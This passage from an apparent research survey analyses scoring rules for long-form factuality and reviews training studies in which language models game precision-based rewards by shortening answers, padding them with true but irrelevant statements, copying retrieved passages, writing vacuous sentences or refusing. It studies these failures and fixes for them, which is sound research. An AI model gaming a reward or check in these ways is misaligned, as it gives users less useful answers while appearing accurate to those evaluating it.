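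Weighting the points in the penalty rule does not solve this either, because a claim worth *w* points if supported and −L*w* if not still has a threshold of L/(1 + L). The rule has to charge for the omission. If leaving out the element costs *m* points, where stating it correctly earns one and getting it wrong costs L, the model should state it when

*p* − L(1 − *p*) > −*m*

or

*p* > (L − *m*)/(1 + L)

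With L = 3, an omission penalty of one point lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50. A penalty of three points lowers it to zero, so the model should name an element even if it has almost no idea which one is right. An evaluator who penalizes a missing vital fact at least as heavily as a false one therefore rewards guessing.

### All-or-nothing scores

Under an all-or-nothing score, the expected score is Q, the probability that the answer contains no error so far. Adding a claim that has probability *p* of being correct changes the expected score to Q*p*, which cannot be higher than Q, so an added claim never helps by itself. An empty answer gets a perfect score unless the rule excludes it.

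Making many claims greatly lowers the chance of passing under this rule, even for a careful model. If an answer makes 30 independent claims, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To pass 90% of the time, the model would need each claim to have a probability of about 0.9965 of being correct.

A designer may add a bonus *b* for each claim to keep answers from shrinking. The expected score is then Q + *b*T, and adding a claim makes it Q*p* + *b*(T + 1). The difference is

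*b* − Q(1 − *p*)

so adding pays if *b* > Q(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − *b*/Q

Suppose *b* is 0.01. For the first claim, Q is 1 and the threshold is 0.99. The threshold falls to 0.90 when Q is 0.10, and to 0.50 when Q is 0.02. Once Q is below 0.01, any claim is worth adding, even one that is certainly false, because there is almost no expected score left to lose. If each of the 30 claims in the chemist's biography has a 0.80 probability of being true, Q is about 0.001, well below 0.01.

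Giving the bonus only for supported claims helps somewhat. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if *pb* > Q(1 − *p*), or *p* > Q/(Q + *b*), which is the penalty rule with L = Q/*b*. With *b* = 0.01, the penalty falls from 100 points when Q is 1 to 1 point when Q is 0.01, so the model still has less reason to be careful as Q falls. Giving the bonus only to answers with no errors removes the problem. The expected score is then Q(1 + *b*T), and Q cancels when comparing the scores with and without the new claim. The 31st claim therefore needs a probability above 1.30/1.31, or 0.992, however doubtful the first 30 were.

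### Precision in longer answers

If a model states its safest facts first, *p* falls as the answer grows, and the scoring rule determines where the model should stop. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tests this with GPT-4o. Precision fell by four points between 100 and 500 words in the biographies, but only from 98.1% to 96.9% in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

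These averages allow a rough estimate of how reliable the additional claims were. Suppose the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, and the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as reliable as a 100-word biography. The next 400 words must then have a precision of about 89.5% to bring the average down to 90.5%. Adding them lowers claim precision, but it raises the score under the penalty rule as long as L is below about 8.5, and under F1@K whenever the answer is still short of K.

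The researchers tested three explanations for the decline:

- *Errors lead to more errors.* They changed a detail in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. However, little else in a biography depends on a birth date, and a wrong profession might do more damage.
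- *Long text makes the model less accurate.* They asked for a section on the person's early life followed by 200 words on their career. When the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- *The model runs out of facts it knows well.* They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, covering the same topics overall. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model could change topic.

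They conclude that running out of facts is the main cause of the decline. The last experiment supports this, although nobody looked inside the model to see which facts it contained. Their checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, but it may reject true facts more often when they are obscure than when they are famous. If so, the real decline would be smaller than the measured one.

A claim's position in the answer may also affect its accuracy. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) used prompts that specified which facts the model should give. Accuracy still declined from the first requested fact to the last, and most models did better when asked for each fact separately. The model did not choose the facts, so running out of facts it knew well cannot explain the decline. A claim's *p* can therefore depend on what else the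 prompt asks for.

### How far the assumptions hold

For a fixed number of claims, precision, weighted precision, the penalty rule and F1@K below K all rise by a constant amount per supported claim or unit of supported weight. Their expected values therefore depend only on each claim's own probability of being supported, even if errors tend to occur together. The all-or-nothing score also depends on whether errors occur together. If thirty claims each have a 0.98 probability of being supported, the answer passes 55% of the time when the claims are independent and 98% of the time when they are always right or wrong together.

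Errors in biographies seem closer to independent. In the response-length study, the correlation between an error in one claim and an error in the next was only about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared at greater distances. *The Curious Case* found "momentum", though, with errors making further errors more likely and successes making further successes more likely. Steps in a mathematical solution depend on each other much more. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence in each step, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. One version multiplied these confidences to predict whether the whole solution was right. It tended to be overconfident about single steps, because high confidence in each step can still produce a low forecast for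 the whole solution. Ten steps at 80%, for example, multiply to 11%, which is a sensible forecast if the solution is probably wrong.

The assumption that a model knows *p* is weaker. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, how much credit they would get for abstaining on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more when the credit was higher. But at the equivalent of L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored worse than if they had never answered, so they must have answered many questions where their chance of being right was below the threshold.

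A model may also have the probability that an answer is correct and fail to use it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Under that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

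The probability in the formulas is the probability that the *checker* accepts the claim, which can be much higher than the probability that the claim is true. The checker in the earlier example accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. It still accepts 24 of the biography's 30 claims on average, so the threshold at K = 64 remains 0.26. But a claim with only an 8% chance of being true has a 26% chance of being accepted, just enough to make it worth adding.

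Finally, training may not find the optimum. Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose three of four sampled responses abstain and earn 0, while the fourth is wrong and earns −L. The average is −L/4 and the standard deviation is 0.43L, so the wrong answer's advantage is −0.75L/0.43L, or −1.7, whether L is 1 or 9. Most groups in the paper's training runs contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty had little effect. This would explain why Wu and colleagues had failed to train a model to respond to a threshold in the prompt.

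He and colleagues removed the division and rescaled the rewards to keep training stable. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, their model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Che and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which training teaches a model to abstain on all questions, including those it would get right. This can happen if answering everything loses points on average. As the chance of answering approaches zero, the reward has less influence on that choice, and the KL penalty pulls the model less strongly back towards the original. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. In their experiment, it took no more than ten training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering questions it could still solve.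 These training studies show that an optimum can be hard to reach, but they all used questions with a single final answer, so they don't show how a model trained to write biographies would behave.

The table below gives the break-even confidence for each rule and its value for the chemist's biography. Under weighted precision, the wrong element has a weight of 4.

| Rule | Adding a claim pays if *p* exceeds | Chemist's biography |
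|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | S/T | 0.80 |
| F1@K, below K | S/(T + K) | 0.26 (K = 64) |
| F1@K, at or above K | about S/T | 0.80 (K = 20) |
| Penalty L, points added up | L/(1 + L) | 0.75 (L = 3) |
| Penalty L, points averaged over claims | S/T | 0.80 |
| Penalty L, with a charge *m* for omitting this claim | (L − *m*)/(1 + L) | 0.50 (L = 3, *m* = 1) |
| Weighted precision | V/W | 0.73 |
| All-or-nothing | no value of *p* | never pays |
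| All-or-nothing plus *b* per claim | 1 − *b*/Q | any claim pays (*b* = 0.01) |

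## What models learn when trained on claim precision

Under claim precision, the best-scoring answer contains only the model's safest claim. Training may not produce such answers, because a model may never get near the optimum or may find another way to raise its score. The usual argument that answers will shrink goes as follows.

1. Claim precision does not penalize omissions.
2. A model can tell, at least roughly, which of its claims are riskier.
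3. Training finds the cheapest way to raise the reward.
4. A model trained on claim precision will therefore drop its riskier claims, and its answers will lose information.

Suppose the model that wrote the chemist's biography gives 20 of its 30 claims a 0.90 chance of being true and the other 10 a 0.60 chance. Leaving out the 10 doubtful claims raises expected precision from 0.80 to 0.90. On average, this removes four false claims, but also six true ones.

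The point about omissions follows from the formula S/T, and there is experimental evidence that models can recognise their riskier claims. The assumption about the easiest way to raise the score is harder to judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a reward compresses many goals into one number. Very different behaviours can then earn the same reward, and training favours those easiest to produce. Chen and colleagues point out, for example, that a model can produce one correct claim much more easily than fifty.

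But a model can also raise its precision by replacing false claims with true ones, by adding safe statements that nobody asked for, or by copying from documents in its prompt. Which of these is easiest depends on the model, the task and the rest of the training setup.

### Factuality tuning in 2023 and 2024

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, were among the first to train on such scores. They collected ten short model-written biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored them with FActScore. In each pair of biographies of the same person with different scores, they marked the one with higher precision as better. They then used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two early open models from Meta, on these pairs.

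They also tried a version without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. Each claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with each other. The table compares the models before and after DPO, on biographies of people who were not in the training data.

| Model and source of the scores | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
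|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, Wikipedia | 56.8% → 81.2% | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
| Llama-1, confidence | 56.8% → 78.3% | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 70.1% → 89.5% | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama-2, confidence | 70.1% → 84.6% | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |

Training Llama-1 on its own confidence cut its unsupported claims by 76% but its supported claims by only 23%. The training used no outside source to identify true claims, so the model must have had some information about which ones were risky. It also lost three supported claims per biography, as expected from the argument.

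The results with Wikipedia contradict the prediction. Although the training signal was plain precision, the number of supported claims rose for both models. It also rose slightly when the researchers repeated the experiment with medical questions. Human raters confirmed the gain in accuracy for Llama-1, from 58% to 85% on biographies, so the models had not merely learned to exploit FActScore. Training did worsen their style, however, as they wrote plainer sentences and some of their biographies no longer followed chronological order.

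The additional true claims probably came from knowledge the models already had but had not been using. A pilot experiment by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, supports this. They trained one model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents, which were more accurate than its own. Its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, presumably because it learned to state details it did not know. When they instead used pairs of the model's own biographies and trained it to prefer the one with the higher FActScore, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6% and the number of supported claims from 13.4 to 15.4.

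In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama-2 70B, and a wide range of instructions. Training only on pairs ranked by precision reduced unsupported claims per biography from 26.8 to 23.9 and supported ones from 21.1 to 19.8. On fact-seeking instructions from a general test set, unsupported claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0 while supported ones rose from 16.7 to 17.5. The loss of information was therefore small and didn't occur on both tests. But a GPT-4 judge preferred the precision-trained model only 40.8% of the time when comparing it with one trained to follow instructions well.

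Their proposed method uses both kinds of pairs, and the resulting model had a win rate of 51.2% against the instruction-trained one. It wrote a detailed biography of the well-known actor Ji Sung but a short one of the lesser-known Marianne McAndrew, about whom the instruction-trained model had made many false claims. Users should arguably want that loss of detail. Amatya and colleagues later retrained these models, with substitutes for some components that were no longer available. Precision improved again, but the win rate was only 37.7%, which undermines the claim that the method improves accuracy without making answers less helpful.

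### Shorter summaries that readers preferred

Research on summarization shows why a shorter text is not always worse. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was the log-probability another model assigned to the article entailing the summary. This reward scores the summary as a whole, but like claim precision, it does not penalize omissions.

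The share of summaries entailed by their articles rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words, and the share of words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. A version with a stronger KL penalty and less random sampling changed less on all three measures, with 83.2% of summaries entailed and an average length of 20.1 words.

Human raters nevertheless considered the shorter summaries better. They judged 78% of them to cover what was important, up from 62% before training, and 61% to be concise, up from 35%. The original model had learned from summaries that often contained details that weren't in the article, so much of what training removed was unsupported. A summary is also supposed to be short, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a request for everything a model knows about a chemist.

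### Matching the answers in each pair for length

Chen and colleagues studied longer answers, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six sets of fact-seeking prompts. The original model averaged 45.0% precision and 23.5 supported claims per answer. They first fine-tuned it on examples with long reasoning before the answer, choosing the most precise of ten candidate answers for each example. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell to 17.5 per answer.

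That drop of about a quarter fits the argument, since the most precise of ten answers will often be a short one. But it may have other causes, because the same training also taught the model a new format with a long chain of reasoning.

For the DPO stage that followed, the researchers selected pairs more carefully. The precision of the better answer had to be more than ten points higher, and the two lengths had to satisfy

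|1 − *ℓ*(better)/*ℓ*(worse)| ≤ 0.1

Without the second condition, the better biography in a pair could simply be the worse one with five false claims removed, and training on that pair with DPO could not separate accuracy from brevity. When the lengths match, the better answer has to contain something else in place of the false claims.

After this training, precision was 67.8% and the model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the original model. But GPT-4o, as judge, preferred its answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. Matching the lengths had preserved the amount of correct information but not the overall quality of the answers.

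### A reward with three parts

For online reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues used a reward with separate terms for precision, detail and relevance. If an answer *y* has S supported claims out of T, its reward is

*R*(*y*) = S/(T + 1) + *λ* log(1 + S) + *μ* · *B*(*y*)

*B*(*y*) is 1 if the original model, used as a judge, rates the answer better than one of its own, and 0 otherwise. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

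The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also rewards longer answers. Amatya and colleagues point out that S/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same. One correct claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. With this formula, the earlier derivation gives a break-even confidence of S/(T + 1). For the previous section's five claims, with probabilities from 0.99 down to 0.80, adding them one by one raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.77. The formula therefore removes the incentive to reduce an answer to one claim, even without the term for detail.

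With a weight of *μ* = 0.1, beating the original model's answer is worth as much as ten points of precision. With a weight of *λ* = 0.1, going from 29 to 44 supported claims is worth about four points, and with *λ* = 0.01 it is worth less than half a point.

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of the terms, starting each time from the fine-tuned model, which averaged 17.5 supported claims per answer. The table gives averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

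| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail (*λ* = 0.01), relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail (*λ* = 0.1), relevance | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

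### More supported claims, but worse answers

The run trained for precision alone is the study's most direct test of the argument. The number of supported claims rose to 30.0, from 23.5 for the original model, and was 71% higher than for the fine-tuned model from which training began. Yet Chen and colleagues write in the same paper that training for precision alone made answers much shorter and less detailed in their experiments, and that earlier studies tended to find the same. They may have seen this in runs not shown in the table, or with a version of the reward that lacked the 1 in the denominator.

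The model's starting point probably matters too. Fine-tuning had already cut a quarter of the supported claims, so the model had correct claims it could restore. Its precision was also only about 56%, so adding any claim more likely than that to be true would raise its expected reward.

The number of supported claims rose, but the win rate fell to 43.5%, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the claims were less relevant to the question. Adding a small reward for detail further raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the model had been adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

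As in the padded biography of the chemist, such statements can raise precision without removing any errors. The argument for shrinking answers does not account for this. A model that runs out of facts about an obscure person can almost always add other true statements. Padding alone does not explain the result here, though, because the number of unsupported claims also fell by more than half.

The answer about Leon Wildes from the researchers' early experiments shows both effects. It said almost nothing about Wildes himself but made many supported claims by stating general facts about immigration law.

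Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. When the reward also gave a large weight to detail, the model made 44.2 supported claims per answer, but the win rate fell below 50% again. With precision and relevance as the reward, the win rate varied by prompt set, from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts.

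In one published example, the trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York leaves out the false founder and the invented figure for annual emergency visits that the original model had given. The answer also gives the hospital's address twice and says that, like many healthcare facilities, Bellevue played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Small differences in the table warrant caution because it contains only one result per setting. With *λ* = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. That incentive seems too small to explain the whole increase, so chance differences between runs may have contributed. No humans checked the claims or compared the answers. The fall in win rate with precision alone is therefore less certain than the broader pattern that both runs without a relevance term lost to the original model.

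Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method using a tenth of the training steps and training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by one to three points, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 on more general questions. The direction of these changes fits the original argument, but the reward barely changed during training, so the run provides little evidence about what longer training would do. They also found irrelevant but supported claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies. Training may not have caused all of these, since their relevance filter also lowered the untrained model's score.

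### Copying from retrieved passages

Many AI systems answer questions using documents they retrieve, and copying from those documents is an easy way to make supported statements. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a question and several retrieved passages. The basic reward is the share of sentences in the answer that a checker finds supported by the passages, so it works like claim precision but counts sentences instead of claims.

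They call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words belong to sequences of five or more words that also occur in the passages. All other sentences are *authored*. If a share *ρ* of the sentences is copied, and the checker accepts a share *s*_c of the copied sentences and *s*_a of the authored ones, the reward is

*R* = *ρs*_c + (1 − *ρ*)*s*_a = *s*_a + *ρ*(*s*_c − *s*_a)

Copying more raises the reward whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. When Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, answered ASQA, a set of factual questions, the checker rejected 4.2% of the copied sentences and 15.3% of the authored ones. The difference in acceptance rates, *s*_c − *s*_a, is therefore 0.111. If the model switches half of its sentences from authored to copied, its reward rises by about 5.5 points, even though it has become no better at putting the passages into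 its own words.

The checker alone does not explain the gap, which also appears in human labels. In an existing collection of 131,087 sentences labelled by people, 1.9% of the copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of the authored ones.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested it on ASQA. In the table, copying is the share of words in long verbatim matches. A *vacuous* sentence is an authored one that the checker accepts even when it is given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the share of expected short answers, such as a name or date, that appear in the response.

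| Training | Reward | Words | Copying | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 56 | 53.4% | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 60 | 44.9% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

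With GRPO and no KL penalty, the reward came close to its maximum while the responses shrank from 74 to 14 words. By the end of training, 81% of the responses contained no authored sentence. The responses lost 81% of their words but only 39% of the expected short answers, so much of the missing text was not essential to the question. Even so, if the model had used the passages better, it would have found more of the expected short answers.

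Llama-3.1-8B instead learned to write short, empty sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8 as its answers shrank from 24 to about eight words, while copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6% and exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Access to passages therefore makes copying easy but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it.

### What the penalties moved

A KL penalty is the usual protection against such extremes. In theory, the best model under a penalty of strength *β* assigns an answer *y* a probability proportional to

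*π*₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

where *π*₀(*y*) is the probability under the original model. Pham and colleagues used *β* = 0.04. If two answers are equally likely at first and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it ends up exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, times as likely as the other. With *β* = 0.4, it would be only 1.3 times as likely. A stronger penalty thus weakens every effect of the reward, but it does not distinguish between a reward earned by copying and one earned by writing better sentences. The summarization results fit this pattern, with the more strongly restrained model gaining less consistency and losing less length.

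In the ASQA experiment, the KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers still became shorter. The shares of vacuous sentences and refusals also rose.

The researchers also subtracted a copying penalty from the reward, while keeping the KL penalty. They set the copying penalty to the measured difference *s*_c − *s*_a, which should cancel the advantage of a copied sentence. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Since the average reward before the copying penalty was 92.0, the checker must have accepted at least 88% of these refusals as supported statements. Refusals also avoided the copying penalty, so they had become one of the safest responses.

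DPO had a similar problem. The researchers repeated it with pairs of answers that contained almost the same amount of copying, much as Chen and colleagues had matched answers for length. Copying still increased, from 38.8% to 44.9%. One possible reason is that the checker also favors authored sentences that stay close to the wording of the passages, so the better answer in a pair can still be the one that relies more on its sources. Matching answers on one feature limits what the model can learn from that feature, but not from other features correlated with it.

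### Credit for individual sentences

Pham and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO, which gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. A copied sentence therefore becomes more likely if the rest of the answer scores well, and a good sentence becomes less likely if it appears next to bad ones. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed in the original models' answers, it would have made 75.5% of the well-supported, informative authored ones more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

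Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words belong to long verbatim matches with the passages.
- The checker does not accept it on the basis of the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability *p* above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

The credit for a sentence that passes all three is

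1 − ln *p*/ln 0.5

which is 0 at *p* = 0.5, 0.58 at *p* = 0.75, 0.85 at *p* = 0.9 and 1 at *p* = 1. The model writes eight answers to each question, and ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in those eight answers. A sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit, divided by the standard deviation. A sentence that fails a test has a credit of zero, so training makes it less likely whenever any other sentence in the group has earned credit.

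This design has a threshold similar to the one for claim precision, because a sentence must receive more than the average credit to become more likely. If the average is 0.60, training discourages a sentence with *p* = 0.75 even though it is probably supported. But stopping early is not an easy way to gain reward, because deleting a weak sentence no longer raises the reward for every other sentence in the answer, and the marker that ends an answer gets no advantage of its own.

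The researchers tested ASC on four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and five question sets, three of which were not used in training. Across the 20 combinations, the share of authored sentences that another AI judge found unsupported fell by 38% at the median. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals fell in every combination. For Qwen3.5-9B, average length over the five sets rose from 97 to 109 words, and exact match on ASQA barely changed, at 44.9 compared with 45.5.

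People checked part of this result by reading one random authored sentence from each of 250 answers. They found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported after training with ASC, compared with 33.2% for the original Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared 75 pairs of whole answers and preferred ASC's answer in 22 and the original model's in 12, with the rest tied. Two AI judges rated the answers about equally good overall, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1% for ASC. The larger share of supported sentences did not make the answers clearly better than the original model's, but the judges rated ASC's answers above those of models trained with the plain reward or with the copy penalty.

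Removing one test at a time shows what each one does. Without the copy test, average copying by Qwen3.5-9B was 33.3%, compared with 22.2% under full ASC and 28.1% before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the share of such sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate doubled on one set of expert questions.

ASC's copy test checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Even so, ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. None of the tests checks whether a sentence is relevant or whether the answer is complete. The method also gives no credit for a justified refusal. When the original model had correctly said that the passages lacked the answer, the judge usually preferred that refusal to ASC's response.

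### Conditions for each kind of loss

Shorter answers are a well-documented result when little holds the model close to its starting point. Both models that Pham and colleagues trained without a KL penalty ended up giving answers of a few words. With the penalty, average length over the five sets of questions fell from 104 to 59 words for Qwen3.5-4B and from 97 to 83 for Qwen3.5-9B, but by less than two words for the two Llama models. Earlier factuality tuning with FActScore even increased the number of supported claims. The evidence therefore doesn't show that training on precision generally makes answers shorter or less detailed. *Only Say What You Know* still describes the terms for detail and relevance as protection against "overly short responses" when it compares this reward with Binary RAR, which rewards only answers without errors.

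The evidence for a loss of *relevance* is narrower and comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model and a GPT-4o judge, though the model's answers show clear examples. The risk is greatest when the checker accepts any claim it can verify on the web and nothing else in the reward depends on the question. Adding a comparison with the original model's answer largely solved the problem in that experiment.

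A model can lose *originality* only when it has text to copy from. Copied sentences contain fewer errors, according to human labels, and several training methods made Qwen3.5-9B copy more. Whether more copying is a loss depends on the use. A lawyer who wants the exact wording of a contract may prefer a quotation, as long as it is the right passage. Someone who asks for an explanation usually needs the passages combined and reworded.

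Pressure towards shorter answers can also be useful. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the opposite failure. Rewarding a model for covering the points on a rubric made its answers more complete but also wordy and less accurate. Compared with the original model's answers, they won only 10.6% of comparisons on one set of medical prompts and 22.1% on another. The study then added a precision term that required each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary. The new answers were shorter, covered about as much of the rubric, and won 68.0% and 74.1% of comparisons.

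## Rewarding only error-free answers, and adding rewards for coverage

Padding an answer with correct claims can raise its claim precision even if its false claims remain. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this by giving an answer 1 if the checker finds no error in it and 0 otherwise. The chemist's biography would still earn 0 with its six errors, however many correct claims were added.

The strict rule also gives no partial credit. A change of style that affects how the extractor splits a sentence can raise a model's claim precision by a point or two, but under the strict rule it matters only if it changes the verdict on the whole answer. The checker doesn't need to split the answer into claims, since one error anywhere makes the answer fail.

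The same strictness has drawbacks. Correcting five of the biography's six errors earns no reward, and a detailed text with one wrong date gets the same reward as a wholly invented one. This is a problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward between the answers in a group. If each of 30 claims independently has an 80% chance of being true, about one biography in 800 will have no errors. In 99% of groups of eight, every answer would then fail and the model would learn nothing from the group.

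An empty answer also passes, because it contains no errors. Even when no answer is empty, if only one in a group passes, it will often be short. In the common version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, a single passing answer among eight gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4 each.

A KL penalty can limit the damage. All error-free answers get the same reward, so in theory training under the penalty raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the relative likelihood of a detailed one and a short one doesn't change. Answers would still get shorter on average, because short answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose the original model writes 10-claim and 30-claim answers equally often, and each claim independently has a 0.90 probability of being true. About eight times as many 10-claim answers as 30-claim answers would be error-free.

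### Binary RAR

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested an all-or-nothing reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They trained two reasoning models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on factual requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The researchers stored up to ten web pages for each request in advance. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a statement that the passages don't mention isn't penalized. The model is also told not to count omissions as errors. Checking the whole answer at once made the reward two to four times faster to compute than VeriScore.

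For evaluation, the researchers used a different pipeline, in which GPT-4.1 extracts claims and GPT-4.1 mini checks each one. They also used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of general requests on which a language model judges answer quality. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. WildHallucinations asks about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure.

| Training | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
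|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained, so it must have had some ability to identify doubtful claims.

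The VeriScore reward reduced errors on WildHallucinations almost as much as Binary RAR did, but it made general answers worse. The researchers found that it led the model to add true but irrelevant information and to write in broad generalities. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta had already run into the same problem and added a relevance term to their reward. This comparison appears to use VeriScore alone, so it does not show that Binary RAR is better than the full Meta reward. The gap on AlpacaEval was also smaller for Qwen3-4B, which scored 43.0 with Binary RAR, 38.4 with VeriScore and 41.7 before training.

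The stopping rule makes the small losses on general tasks less surprising. The researchers ended a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so they partly selected for models that kept their other skills. The VeriScore model still lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

Binary RAR also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this, but the paper also lists 0.001 for the main run with the 8B model. Either early stopping prevented the problem in that run, or one of the listed values is wrong.

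Three variants of the reward help to show which parts of the design matter:

- *A threshold on VeriScore.* An answer earned 1 if its VeriScore reached a cutoff of 0.5. General answers still got worse.
- *The share of claims without a contradiction.* The model learned to make correct statements that were less relevant.
- *A rating from 0 to 10.* The same verifier rated the whole answer, and the model exploited its preference for certain styles.

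Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the reward must be binary and judge the answer as a whole. The first variant is a weak test of this conclusion because an answer can pass with half of its claims unsupported, so the reward is not all-or-nothing in the sense used here.

### A checklist for each question

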